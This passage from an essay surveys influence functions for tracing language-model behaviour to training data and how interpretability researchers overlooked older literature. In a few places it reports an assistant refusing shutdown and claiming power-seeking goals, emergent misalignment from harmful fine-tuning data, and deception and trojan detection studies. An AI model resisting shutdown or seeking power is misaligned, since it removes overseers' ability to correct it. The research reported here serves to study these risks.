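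Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much these violations matter. They first used a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

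Koh and Liang's good result held for the small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a correlation of 0.95 for the test image with the highest loss. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, the correlation was 0.24. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, where several deep networks did better without weight decay than with it.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. The test itself may explain part of the failure. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images for two more passes, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, which could far exceed the effect of removing a single image. They suggested removing groups of images instead. But the first-order formula becomes less accurate as the group grows, which is why *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box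 Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) had proposed adding a second-order term.

### The question the estimates answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three come from differences in what the two procedures do:

1. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
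2. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, which retraining doesn't.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.

The other two parts are calculation errors from the first-order approximation and the inexact solution for H⁻¹v. In experiments on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch.

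The four numbers illustrate the third. Suppose training stopped at 5, before reaching the mean of 4. Continuing training without the 10 lowers the estimate by 3, to 2. Continuing with the 10 would have lowered it by 1, to 4, so removing the 10 accounts for only 2 of the 3.

What the usual estimates do approximate is the answer to this question: starting from the network as it is, how would its parameters change if one pushed up the loss on this example while keeping the network's predictions on the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to what they are now? Bae and colleagues called the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It minimises

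(1/n) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ stands for the trained parameters, and D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a prediction has moved. For squared error, D is proportional to the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The trained network minimizes the objective when ε is zero, so the question makes sense even if training stopped early.

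They removed random training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates for the test loss with three possible standards:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
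| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The low correlations are noisy because the experiments used only 20 removals per network. They are also lower than many of the correlations in the 2020 study, which tested the 40 most influential images, whose effects are easier to measure.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and so are not fragile. This gave people who develop the algorithms a well-defined target to check an approximation against. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without certain data. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses don't require knowing this, such as finding mislabelled examples, which they showed can be done with the PBRF. It is required to support a claim that a model would not have learned a behaviour without a given document.

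Later work has largely accepted the PBRF as the new target. Barez and colleagues write that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and present the PBRF as the way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, compares its estimates with the PBRF instead of with the results of retraining.

### Reaching 52 billion parameters

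By 2022, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image transformers with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They had to reduce the computation needed to multiply by the inverse curvature matrix and to calculate a gradient for every candidate training text.

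For the first, they used a method from second-order optimisation, which speeds up training by taking curvature into account. The method, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), uses the structure of a network's layers. The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, the input's activation times the gradient at the output. Each entry of the curvature matrix is therefore an average of terms such as

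aᵢaₖ × sⱼsₗ

K-FAC treats activations (a) and output gradients (s) as independent, so it replaces the average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ with the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of sⱼsₗ. It also treats the layers as independent.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this with two matrices, one 1,000 by 1,000 and the other 4,000 by 4,000, which have 17 million entries together. Inverting these two is enough to invert the whole approximation. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. It keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the actual gradients, which adds 4 million numbers for the same layer. To reduce computation further, the team analysed only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer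 that process each token separately, and ignored the attention layers.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster for several queries, because LiSSA needs a new calculation for each one. Both were more accurate than a simple comparison of gradients. Nobody retrained a large model as a check, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects people care about.

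Computing the gradients of the whole training corpus would have taken about as much computation as training the model, and each query would have needed its own pass. One way the team avoided this was to filter the training texts for each query with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query, and keep the top 10,000. But this filter removes the cases in which a model generalises between texts with few words in common.

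The alternative was query batching, which computes each training text's gradient once and uses it for many queries. This works because the gradient doesn't depend on the query, but all the query gradients must fit in memory. The team compressed each layer's query gradient to a rank-32 matrix, with negligible error, and could then hold hundreds at once. They scanned at least 10 million unfiltered texts of 512 tokens each, which is only a fraction of the corpus.

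### What they found

In the smallest model, the most influential texts often just shared words with the query. When the query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the top texts for the 810-million-parameter model contained words such as "continue" and "existing" but had little to do with the subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Larger models also generalised more between languages. English texts that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean or Turkish translation in the smallest model, but had a clear influence in the largest.

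These comparisons rely on people reading selected texts. Grosse and colleagues left out texts whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens because these texts often looked irrelevant, but they could not say whether the texts reflected errors in the method or real effects. Some of the published examples were only the second, third or fourth most influential text.

No single text dominated an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Apart from famous quotations, the team found no clear case of the assistant copying a training text. When they tested six well-known passages, the top-ranked texts always contained the exact words, so the method could at least detect obvious memorisation.

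Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. For the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", about an invented person, a training text had a strong influence if the name came after the description. If the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the description made no further difference, which suggests that only the name still mattered. For an English-to-Mandarin translation, putting the Mandarin first reduced one text's influence from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent words it has already read and its upper layers represent words it is about to predict, so learning one representation doesn't directly update the other. They add that the effect might be specific to influence functions, which describe only small changes around the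 final parameters. A full training run could still teach a model to generalise across word orders.

Grosse and colleagues also studied cases in which an early assistant played the part of a misaligned AI, for example by saying that its goal was to gain power and resources. For the largest model they analyzed, the most influential texts were nearly all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. They conclude that the model was imitating such descriptions at an abstract level, and count this as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. The evidence is weak because the same articles could also be the most influential texts for a model that had learned to plan from them. The analysis also covered only pretraining, and used models smaller than the assistant that had given the answers.

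### Repurposing by the people who built the tools

Roger Grosse and James Martens introduced K-FAC in 2015 to make training faster. Grosse and Juhan Bae, who shared the lead on the 2023 paper, had also worked together on the PBRF. The 2023 paper credits Hampel for influence functions, Koh and Liang for bringing them to deep learning, and Thomas George and others for EK-FAC. Koh and Liang had cited Jaeckel, Cook and Weisberg. Every step was clearly repurposing, which is less certain for some of the other methods. The same people carried much of the knowledge from one field to the next.

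Bae and Grosse had helped to explain why influence estimates disagree with the results of retraining. Because of that work, "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023) could state this limitation in its introduction and test its estimates against a suitable target.

### Sampling instead of inverting

A newer approach avoids the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider many possible settings of the parameters near the trained ones, with settings that fit the data better counting for more. They then measure how the loss on a training example varies with the quantity of interest across these settings. If the two tend to fall together, the example has a strong influence. In symbols, the influence of an example on a quantity φ is

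−Cov(L(z, θ), φ(θ))

The Bayesian method gives the same answer as the old formula for the four numbers. If each θ is weighted in proportion to exp(−total loss), then θ is normally distributed with mean 4 and variance 1/4. The covariance between ½(10 − θ)² and θ is −6 × 1/4 = −1.5, so removing the 10 should lower θ by about 1.5.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) traces the idea to 2017 statistical work by Ryan Giordano and others. Kreer and colleagues added a version that stays near the trained parameters and that researchers can estimate by sampling in networks with billions of parameters. It works even when the Hessian has no inverse, though the result depends on how far from the trained parameters one samples.

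In 2025 Bruno Mlodozeniec and others questioned the aim of predicting a single retraining run, because random differences between runs can have a large effect on the result of leaving out one example. A distributional approach instead predicts how removing the example would change the whole range of models that training might produce. This would also avoid the problem on ImageNet, where ordinary variation between runs could hide the effect of one image.

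### Tests on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the texts that influence functions pick out are related to what the model learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without sentences that had a certain property, such as reflexives like "himself". They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since it had presumably learned the answers from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question had the property. To isolate the property, they ranked sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on a wrong one.

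The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property. The best figure was 51% for two other kinds of grammar and 30% for reflexives. For facts, such as the capital of a country, it was 35% for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, a 2025 method with a simpler curvature matrix, did best on facts. Comparing gradients without any curvature matrix consistently did worst.

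BM25, the search formula that Grosse's team had used as a filter, found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on one other kind of grammar, and did worse in the remaining cases. The test on facts was somewhat unfair to BM25, because subtracting the score for the wrong answer left it searching for little more than the name in the right one. BM25 had done better in earlier comparisons. Ekin Akyürek and others found in 2022 that it traced facts better than a gradient-based method, and Tyler Chang and others found in 2025 that it beat their own TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact. In another 2025 study, by Laura Ruis and others, EK-FAC ranked texts supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases, with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters.

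But a text can help a model learn a fact without stating it. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with only one name may have mattered. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with both names, and for rarer names every sentence with either, the model's accuracy on facts that the corpus covered well fell by only about 3 points, from 20.5%. So a search engine is better for finding a source that states a fact, but the model didn't necessarily learn the fact from that source. Testing this would require removing the top-ranked sentences and retraining, which this study did not do.

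Such checks take a lot of compute even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions by retraining. Researchers who have made the comparison on large language models report mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

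### Tracing unwanted behaviour

Influence functions are better suited to safety work on fine-tuning than on pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and retraining is more often feasible. Studying fine-tuning also addresses a gap in the 2023 work, which covered only pretraining. One target is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

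*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used approximate influence functions to rank the examples in such datasets, then fine-tuned models on examples with high or low scores. High-scoring examples produced more misalignment and low-scoring ones less, so the ranking did identify, to some extent, which examples cause it. Why those examples had more influence remained unclear. They tended to be more wrong and more assertive, but selecting for those qualities worked less well than selecting by influence. The top examples also differed between models, so a developer could use the method to clean a dataset for one model but would have little basis for assuming that the same examples are the harmful ones for another.

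The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the Hessian approximation. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, 2026 work by Matthew Kowal and others found that measuring influence on the loss for a bad answer tends to turn up training examples related to the answer's general subject. Measuring influence on a concept that represents the unwanted trait found relevant examples more directly.

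There are also more attribution methods to choose from. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues reverse the procedure by training the model slightly towards and away from a text it has written, then finding the training examples whose loss changes most. They still call attribution a fundamental open problem. Different methods can rank the training examples differently, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. That would be a serious problem if courts or companies used the scores to decide who gets paid for training data. A safety team can already use the scores to choose which examples to investigate, provided it has the resources to retrain the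 model without them.

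## Why older work was missed: communities, terminology and citation habits

People who had worked on influence functions for years applied them to language models, so little knowledge of the earlier work was lost. By contrast, many of the safety researchers who adopted probes and sparse autoencoders belonged to a community that had formed around image networks, published mostly on forums, and used its own vocabulary.

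### A term coined for image networks

In 2020, interpretability research on images mostly used saliency maps. Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI had begun a series of online articles about circuits, groups of connected neurons that carry out a small task. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which people increasingly distrusted after tests such as those by Adebayo and colleagues. Machine learning research was then largely about images. In the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language-processing ones.

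In 2021 the series moved to language models, after several of its contributors joined Anthropic. The contrast with saliency maps mattered much less there, because language researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods and had spent about five years working with probes, single neurons and interventions. They had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newcomers did discover new things, such as induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern (after "ABABA", they help the model predict "B"). But Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the newcomers' goals and methods a direct continuation of the existing field.

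Mechanistic interpretability researchers and language researchers rarely met. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some mechanistic researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers did not know that this community was growing, and its members may have assumed that language researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

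Reading lists prolonged the neglect of older work. Popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022, which left out SPINE (2017), the work on random encoders from 2018 and 2019, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) and amnesic probing (2020). A newcomer could follow such a guide carefully and still miss most of the early warnings about probes.

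The complaints became public when mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the review of probing, said in 2023 that Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had ignored a large body of work from the previous five years in their paper on controlling language models through their representations. Michael Saxon made a similar complaint but partly blamed the language-processing conferences, whose limits on publicising preprints discouraged some mechanistic researchers from submitting. The conferences have since relaxed those limits.

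Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published interpretability research in language processing by 2019, so they are on one side of the dispute they describe. But they discussed their account with Olah, Belinkov and Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher. Their evidence of frustration is a few social media posts, which can't show how many people felt the same way.

### Casper's complaint from inside AI safety

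Stephen Casper, himself a safety researcher, gave the most detailed version of the complaint. In the fifth post of a series that began with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (February 2023), he argued that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. He recalled often hearing them advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature, though one person's recollection doesn't show how common the advice was. He also pointed to an interpretability survey he co-wrote in 2022. Of its 21 subsections, one was about circuits, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four.

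Casper's examples vary in strength. One was an activation function that Anthropic introduced in 2022, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. Neuroscientists call this lateral inhibition, and AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used a form of it. He thought Anthropic's discussion of related work made the technique look newer than it was. Another was contrast-consistent search, which he saw as a kind of probing under a new name.

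Casper also compared explaining a circuit to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification. To explain a circuit, a researcher has to come up with a program that does what the circuit does, and computer scientists already know that automating this is very hard for large problems. One reader commented that calling this reinvention was far too strong. That objection seems right, because Casper had found a neighbouring field that might help rather than an earlier version of the same method.

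Casper's comparison between deception and trojans is closer. A trojan is a hidden behaviour, usually planted through the training data, that a particular cue triggers. He thought detecting deceptive models was almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans. A commenter replied that a trojan changes a model's behaviour sharply when the cue appears, while deception depends on the reasoning behind an action and may not change behaviour so visibly. The experiments with Hubinger's models partly support both views, since planted triggers proved useful for studying deception but may be easier to detect than deception that nobody planted.

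### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's main example was superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and others described neural representations as "entangled" when the factors behind the data, such as an object's position and the lighting, are mixed across neurons. Many later papers studied how to disentangle these factors. Olah's group wrote about polysemantic neurons instead, and proposed superposition as the explanation. Casper concluded that two groups were working on the same problems under different names.

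A small example shows where the two ideas differ. Suppose the cat direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the happy direction is (−0.6, 0.8). The directions are at right angles, but neither lies along an axis. For a sentence with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1, the activation is

2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2).

Both neurons respond to both features, so the features are entangled. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees lines them up with the two directions, and the new coordinates are

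0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 and −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.

Each coordinate now gives the strength of one feature, and this works for any strengths.

Three features can also lie in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These features are in superposition. A rotation keeps the angles between them, so it can line up at most one of them with an axis. The first neuron's value is 1 when only the first feature is present at strength 1, but 0.5 when the second is present too, also at strength 1. Stretching or skewing the plane doesn't help either, because two numbers can't represent three that vary independently. Recovering the features therefore depends on their sparsity.

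Polysemantic neurons occur with and without superposition, so they suggest it but don't prove it, as *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* notes. When there are no more features than dimensions, a suitable rotation or independent component analysis may be enough to recover them, but superposition calls for an overcomplete dictionary.

"Superposition" and "entanglement" describe the same symptom, and the researchers who use these terms all want one unit per meaningful property. But the causes can differ, and Casper went too far in equating the two. It would have been more defensible to call superposition one kind of entanglement, since people use "entanglement" loosely enough to cover it. He was right that the older literature was worth reading. It includes the result by Locatello's group that Farquhar and colleagues mention in their critique of contrast-consistent search.

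Both ideas have older roots. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others developed distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. In 1989 Simon Thorpe explained how such a code can represent more concepts than it has units. In 1990 Paul Smolensky stored several pieces of a structure in one vector by adding their vectors together, and called this superposition. Sanjeev Arora and others used the same term in their 2016 work on language. They found that the vector of a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and they used sparse coding to recover those meanings. Researchers now do something very similar with sparse autoencoders.

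Citations to this work improved over time. Casper found that Olah's group mentioned the entanglement literature in 2020 in one sentence, without a citation. The group evidently knew of the literature, so this was not a rediscovery, but readers got little help in finding it. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic, including Olah, published a long study of superposition in small networks. They discussed disentanglement, neuroscience and compressed sensing, and cited Thorpe, Arora and Bengio. They also argued, on grounds similar to the rotation example, that disentanglement was a different problem. Casper acknowledged that this discussion was much more thorough.

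People kept asking Anthropic how superposition related to distributed representations, so its researchers answered in an informal note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their interpretability work. The note borrows Thorpe's example of coloured shapes. If one neuron represents "red" and another "square", a red square activates both. The code is distributed, but each neuron still has one meaning, so there is no superposition. The researchers said they did not know the older research comprehensively, made no claim of novelty, and asked readers to send references.

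### One swap, several names

Activation patching is a clearer case of renaming. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit a group led by Jesse Vig and another led by Atticus Geiger with first applying this to neural networks in 2020.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that one of its internal units stores the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3, the output is 6. On the input 4, 5, 6, the unit should hold 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 again but replaces the unit's value with the one from the run on 4, 5, 6. The new output depends on what the unit stores:

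| What the unit stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Only the first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The total of all three | 15 |
| Something the network does not use | 6 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, and repeating the swap with many pairs of inputs makes a coincidence unlikely. Unlike a probe, the swap also shows whether the network uses the stored sum. If the network doesn't use it, the output stays at 6.

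Vig's group presented the technique as causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, and used it to study gender bias in language models. Geiger's group called it interchange interventions and used it to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Both preprints appeared in April 2020, so the groups probably reached the idea independently. This would be simultaneous discovery rather than rediscovery, since neither group had an older published version to miss.

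In 2022 a group led by Kevin Meng used a related technique, which it called causal tracing, to find where a language model stores facts. Nanda's popular guide to the field, published the same year, called the technique activation patching and credited it to Meng's paper. The guide classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as an example of how hard it had become to tell the two fields apart by their methods.

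In the comments on Casper's post, one reader thought that causal scrubbing, a method safety researchers published in 2022 for testing explanations of a network, was closely related to Geiger's work and might be another duplicated effort. Both methods replace activations with activations from other inputs and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A researcher who knew only one of the names could easily have missed work published under the others.

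### In defence of the newcomers

Some of Casper's readers saw little to complain about. One wrote that reinventing, renaming and starting from scratch are valuable parts of scholarship. In this commenter's experience, groups often work on the same topic but much more rarely do exactly the same technical work, and nobody can engage with everything. The commenter wanted Casper to name work presented as new that a specific earlier paper had already done.

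That demand is fair, but few of the examples fully meet it. Anthropic's activation function comes close if Casper is right about how Anthropic's paper presented the function. Activation patching doesn't, because Nanda credited another group, although not the earliest one.

Replying as scasper, Casper accepted that reframing an idea can be productive, but he objected that the new terms for entanglement had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. He also thought the older literature, unlike the safety community, had produced useful methods for training networks to be more interpretable from the start.

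Saphra and Wiegreffe are more generous to the mechanistic community than many of the posts they collect. They credit it with making interpretability popular and warn their colleagues not to take its energy and resources for granted. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. Many language researchers now use the label "mechanistic" themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe think it has come to cover all interpretability research, whereas *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not broadly adopted it. Neither paper counts how often researchers use it.

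The communities have moved closer since 2024. Nanda, Geiger, Casper and researchers from Anthropic all contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. The Bau Lab's university course page *Geometry of Distributed Representations* covers the Elhage paper under the older name.

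Other evidence suggests that researchers still tend to overlook older work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, covers work from 2018 onwards, emphasizes 2025 and 2026, and excludes classical machine learning models. It makes an exception for foundational work. Without that exception, its rules would exclude the first papers on all five methods traced here.

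### Do other fields forget as much?

Researchers outside AI safety also cite mostly recent work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied the references of about 71,500 language-processing papers. About 62% of the cited papers had come out in the five years before the citing paper. The share of cited papers that was at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021.

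The fall is smaller in absolute terms, because reference lists grew by 42% over those seven years. For every 100 references in a 2014 paper, about 30 were old. A 2021 paper had 142 references for every 100 in 2014, and 17.5% of them, or about 25, were old. By this rough calculation, the average paper cited only about a sixth fewer old papers, but many more new ones.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) doubted that the bias toward citing recent work was peculiar to language researchers. They collected about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and calculated the average age of their references.

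| Field | Average age in 2013 (years) | Average age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Theoretical particle physics | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Nguyen and Eger found that references became newer in all the AI fields they studied, but not in most of the established fields. They think this is a natural result of fast growth. Submissions to the main language-processing conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, doubling about every four years. If a field had always grown at that rate and its authors chose references at random from all its earlier papers, the average reference would be about 5.5 years old. The actual average for language processing in 2022 was 6.2 years. Steady growth would also keep the average constant, and the actual average barely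 changed between 2020 and 2022. Real authors don't choose at random, and they cite other fields too, but the calculation shows that references can become this recent without anybody preferring new work.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree. They sampled a database of about 240 million papers and compared 20 broad fields, along with language processing and machine learning. Papers in language processing cited the most recent work, with references averaging 9.4 years old, compared with 9.6 in machine learning, 11.6 in linguistics and 14.9 in history. (The figure for language processing is well above Nguyen and Eger's because the datasets differ, so figures are comparable only within each study.) Citations to work more than ten years old had fallen from their peak by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, but also by 4.6% in linguistics and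 2.8% in mathematics. They conclude that many fields are turning away from older work and that growth does not directly explain it.

Their main test of the growth explanation is weak. They divide the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers and find that the adjusted figure also falls. But this figure would fall in any growing field where the average age stayed the same, so the adjustment can't remove the effect of growth. A stronger point is that growth has not always lowered the age of references. In computer science, the number of papers and the age of references rose together between 2000 and 2010, with a correlation of 0.62, and moved in opposite directions in the following decade. The internet may have offset the growth in new papers during the earlier period by making old ones much easier to find.

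None of these studies can show whether the papers that authors left out were relevant. References could average six years old because authors read carefully in a field where most of the useful work is new. But authors could also have missed relevant papers without changing the average much, since some of the omissions Belinkov complained about were only five years old.

AI safety has grown even faster than language processing. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, counting research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of all the safety papers in those six years, 59% came from 2025, so a newcomer who sampled them at random would mostly read papers from that year.

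There is also evidence that safety researchers form a fairly closed group, at least in relation to AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across the two fields and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They did not compare safety researchers with language researchers. Because they looked at co-authorship, people who read and cited each other without working together would still appear separate.

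*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of the references in ten alignment papers. None of the papers cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim, or an external red-team study that deliberately tried to break it. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and a paper that presents a new result can hardly cite a replication of it.

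These studies don't show whether safety papers cite newer work than other machine learning papers from the same year. The conference datasets also exclude forum posts, where most mechanistic research appeared until 2023. Rapid growth and a preference for recent work are common across AI, so they can't explain why safety researchers in particular missed the language-processing literature. The separate forums, the new vocabulary and the guides that began in 2021 are better explanations, and all three are easier to change than the field's growth.

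## Whether knowing the literature speeds research up

A researcher who misses an older paper can lose anything from an afternoon to several years. Publication dates give a rough idea of the avoidable delay, which is the time from when the new field meets a problem to when it adopts the published remedy. This delay is usually much shorter than the age of the idea when it is reused, which can be decades. Nobody working on language models could have saved 29 years by reading about independent component analysis (ICA) in 1994, because the models didn't exist yet.

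### How long the remedies went unused

The figures below are simple arithmetic on publication dates. The month in which each problem arose is a judgement call.

| Method | First published | Problem arises for sparse autoencoders | Adopted or properly tested | Age on return | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the k largest values (TopK) | December 2013 | October 2023 (Anthropic's first paper) | June 2024 | 10½ years | 8 months |
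| Random-network control | October 2018 | May 2024 (autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet) | January 2025 | 6 years | 8 months |
| ICA | 1994 | September 2023 (first published comparison) | June 2026 | 32 years | 2 years 9 months |

The length of the TopK delay depends heavily on the starting date. It is 18 months if counted from December 2022, when Lee Sharkey and others posted early results with sparse autoencoders on a forum. It is four months if counted from February 2024, when Wright and Sharkey described how an L1 penalty makes the values of active latents too small.

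Even so, the delays are upper bounds on the time that reading could have saved, because the models, the compute and a motive also had to exist. Gao and colleagues found that TopK's lead over an L1 penalty widened as they added latents, so a team training small dictionaries in 2023 had less reason to switch. Gao and colleagues also had to learn how training scales, which no paper from 2013 could tell them. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens an autoencoder needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so a dictionary a thousand times larger needs about 90 times as many tokens. Some of the eight months presumably went on experiments like these, which would have taken just as long after a literature review.

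The delay for ICA shrinks for similar reasons. Liu and Han had to modify the algorithm to keep it numerically stable on activations, and they drew on studies of outliers in transformers that began to appear in 2022. They also needed a reason to want a method that used less compute and storage, and that reason came in 2024 with Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Each of its hundreds of autoencoders trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the saved activations took up more than 20 million gigabytes. The delay is under two years if measured from Gemma Scope.

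The delay for the random-network control looks the most avoidable. Anthropic's researchers had already run the control on a one-layer model in 2023, and repeating it on a larger model required only another round of training.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because it can only include methods that somebody eventually picked up. If a useful method is still unread in a signal processing journal, its delay is still growing and nobody can count it. Calendar time also understates the lost work when many groups meet the same problem at once, since ten teams that each lose a month lose ten months of work in total.

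### The case for reading first

Researchers can learn published remedies quickly. Makhzani and Frey's 2013 paper takes an hour or two to read, and it describes dead units and a schedule that prevented them in its experiments. Researchers can also quickly check whether a proof applies, because proofs state their conditions. A reader can show in a few lines of algebra that the paper's guarantee does not apply to a dictionary of modern size.

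Knowing the literature may help researchers most with failures they wouldn't otherwise notice. They will notice if most of an autoencoder's latents are dead, whether or not they have read about the problem, but a probe with 97% accuracy looks fine, and they may never think to check whether it would also learn random labels.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has measured something close to what researchers lose by working without a particular paper, though it tested AI agents and not people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

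That makes reading the paper look well worth the effort, but it is only one target, and the agents had no way of knowing which direction had led to its result. One way to isolate the value of reading would be to give the same agents related papers from the preceding years and see how much closer they got. The discovery was also recent, and a thirty-year-old idea that is now in textbooks is probably much easier to reinvent.

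### The case for building first

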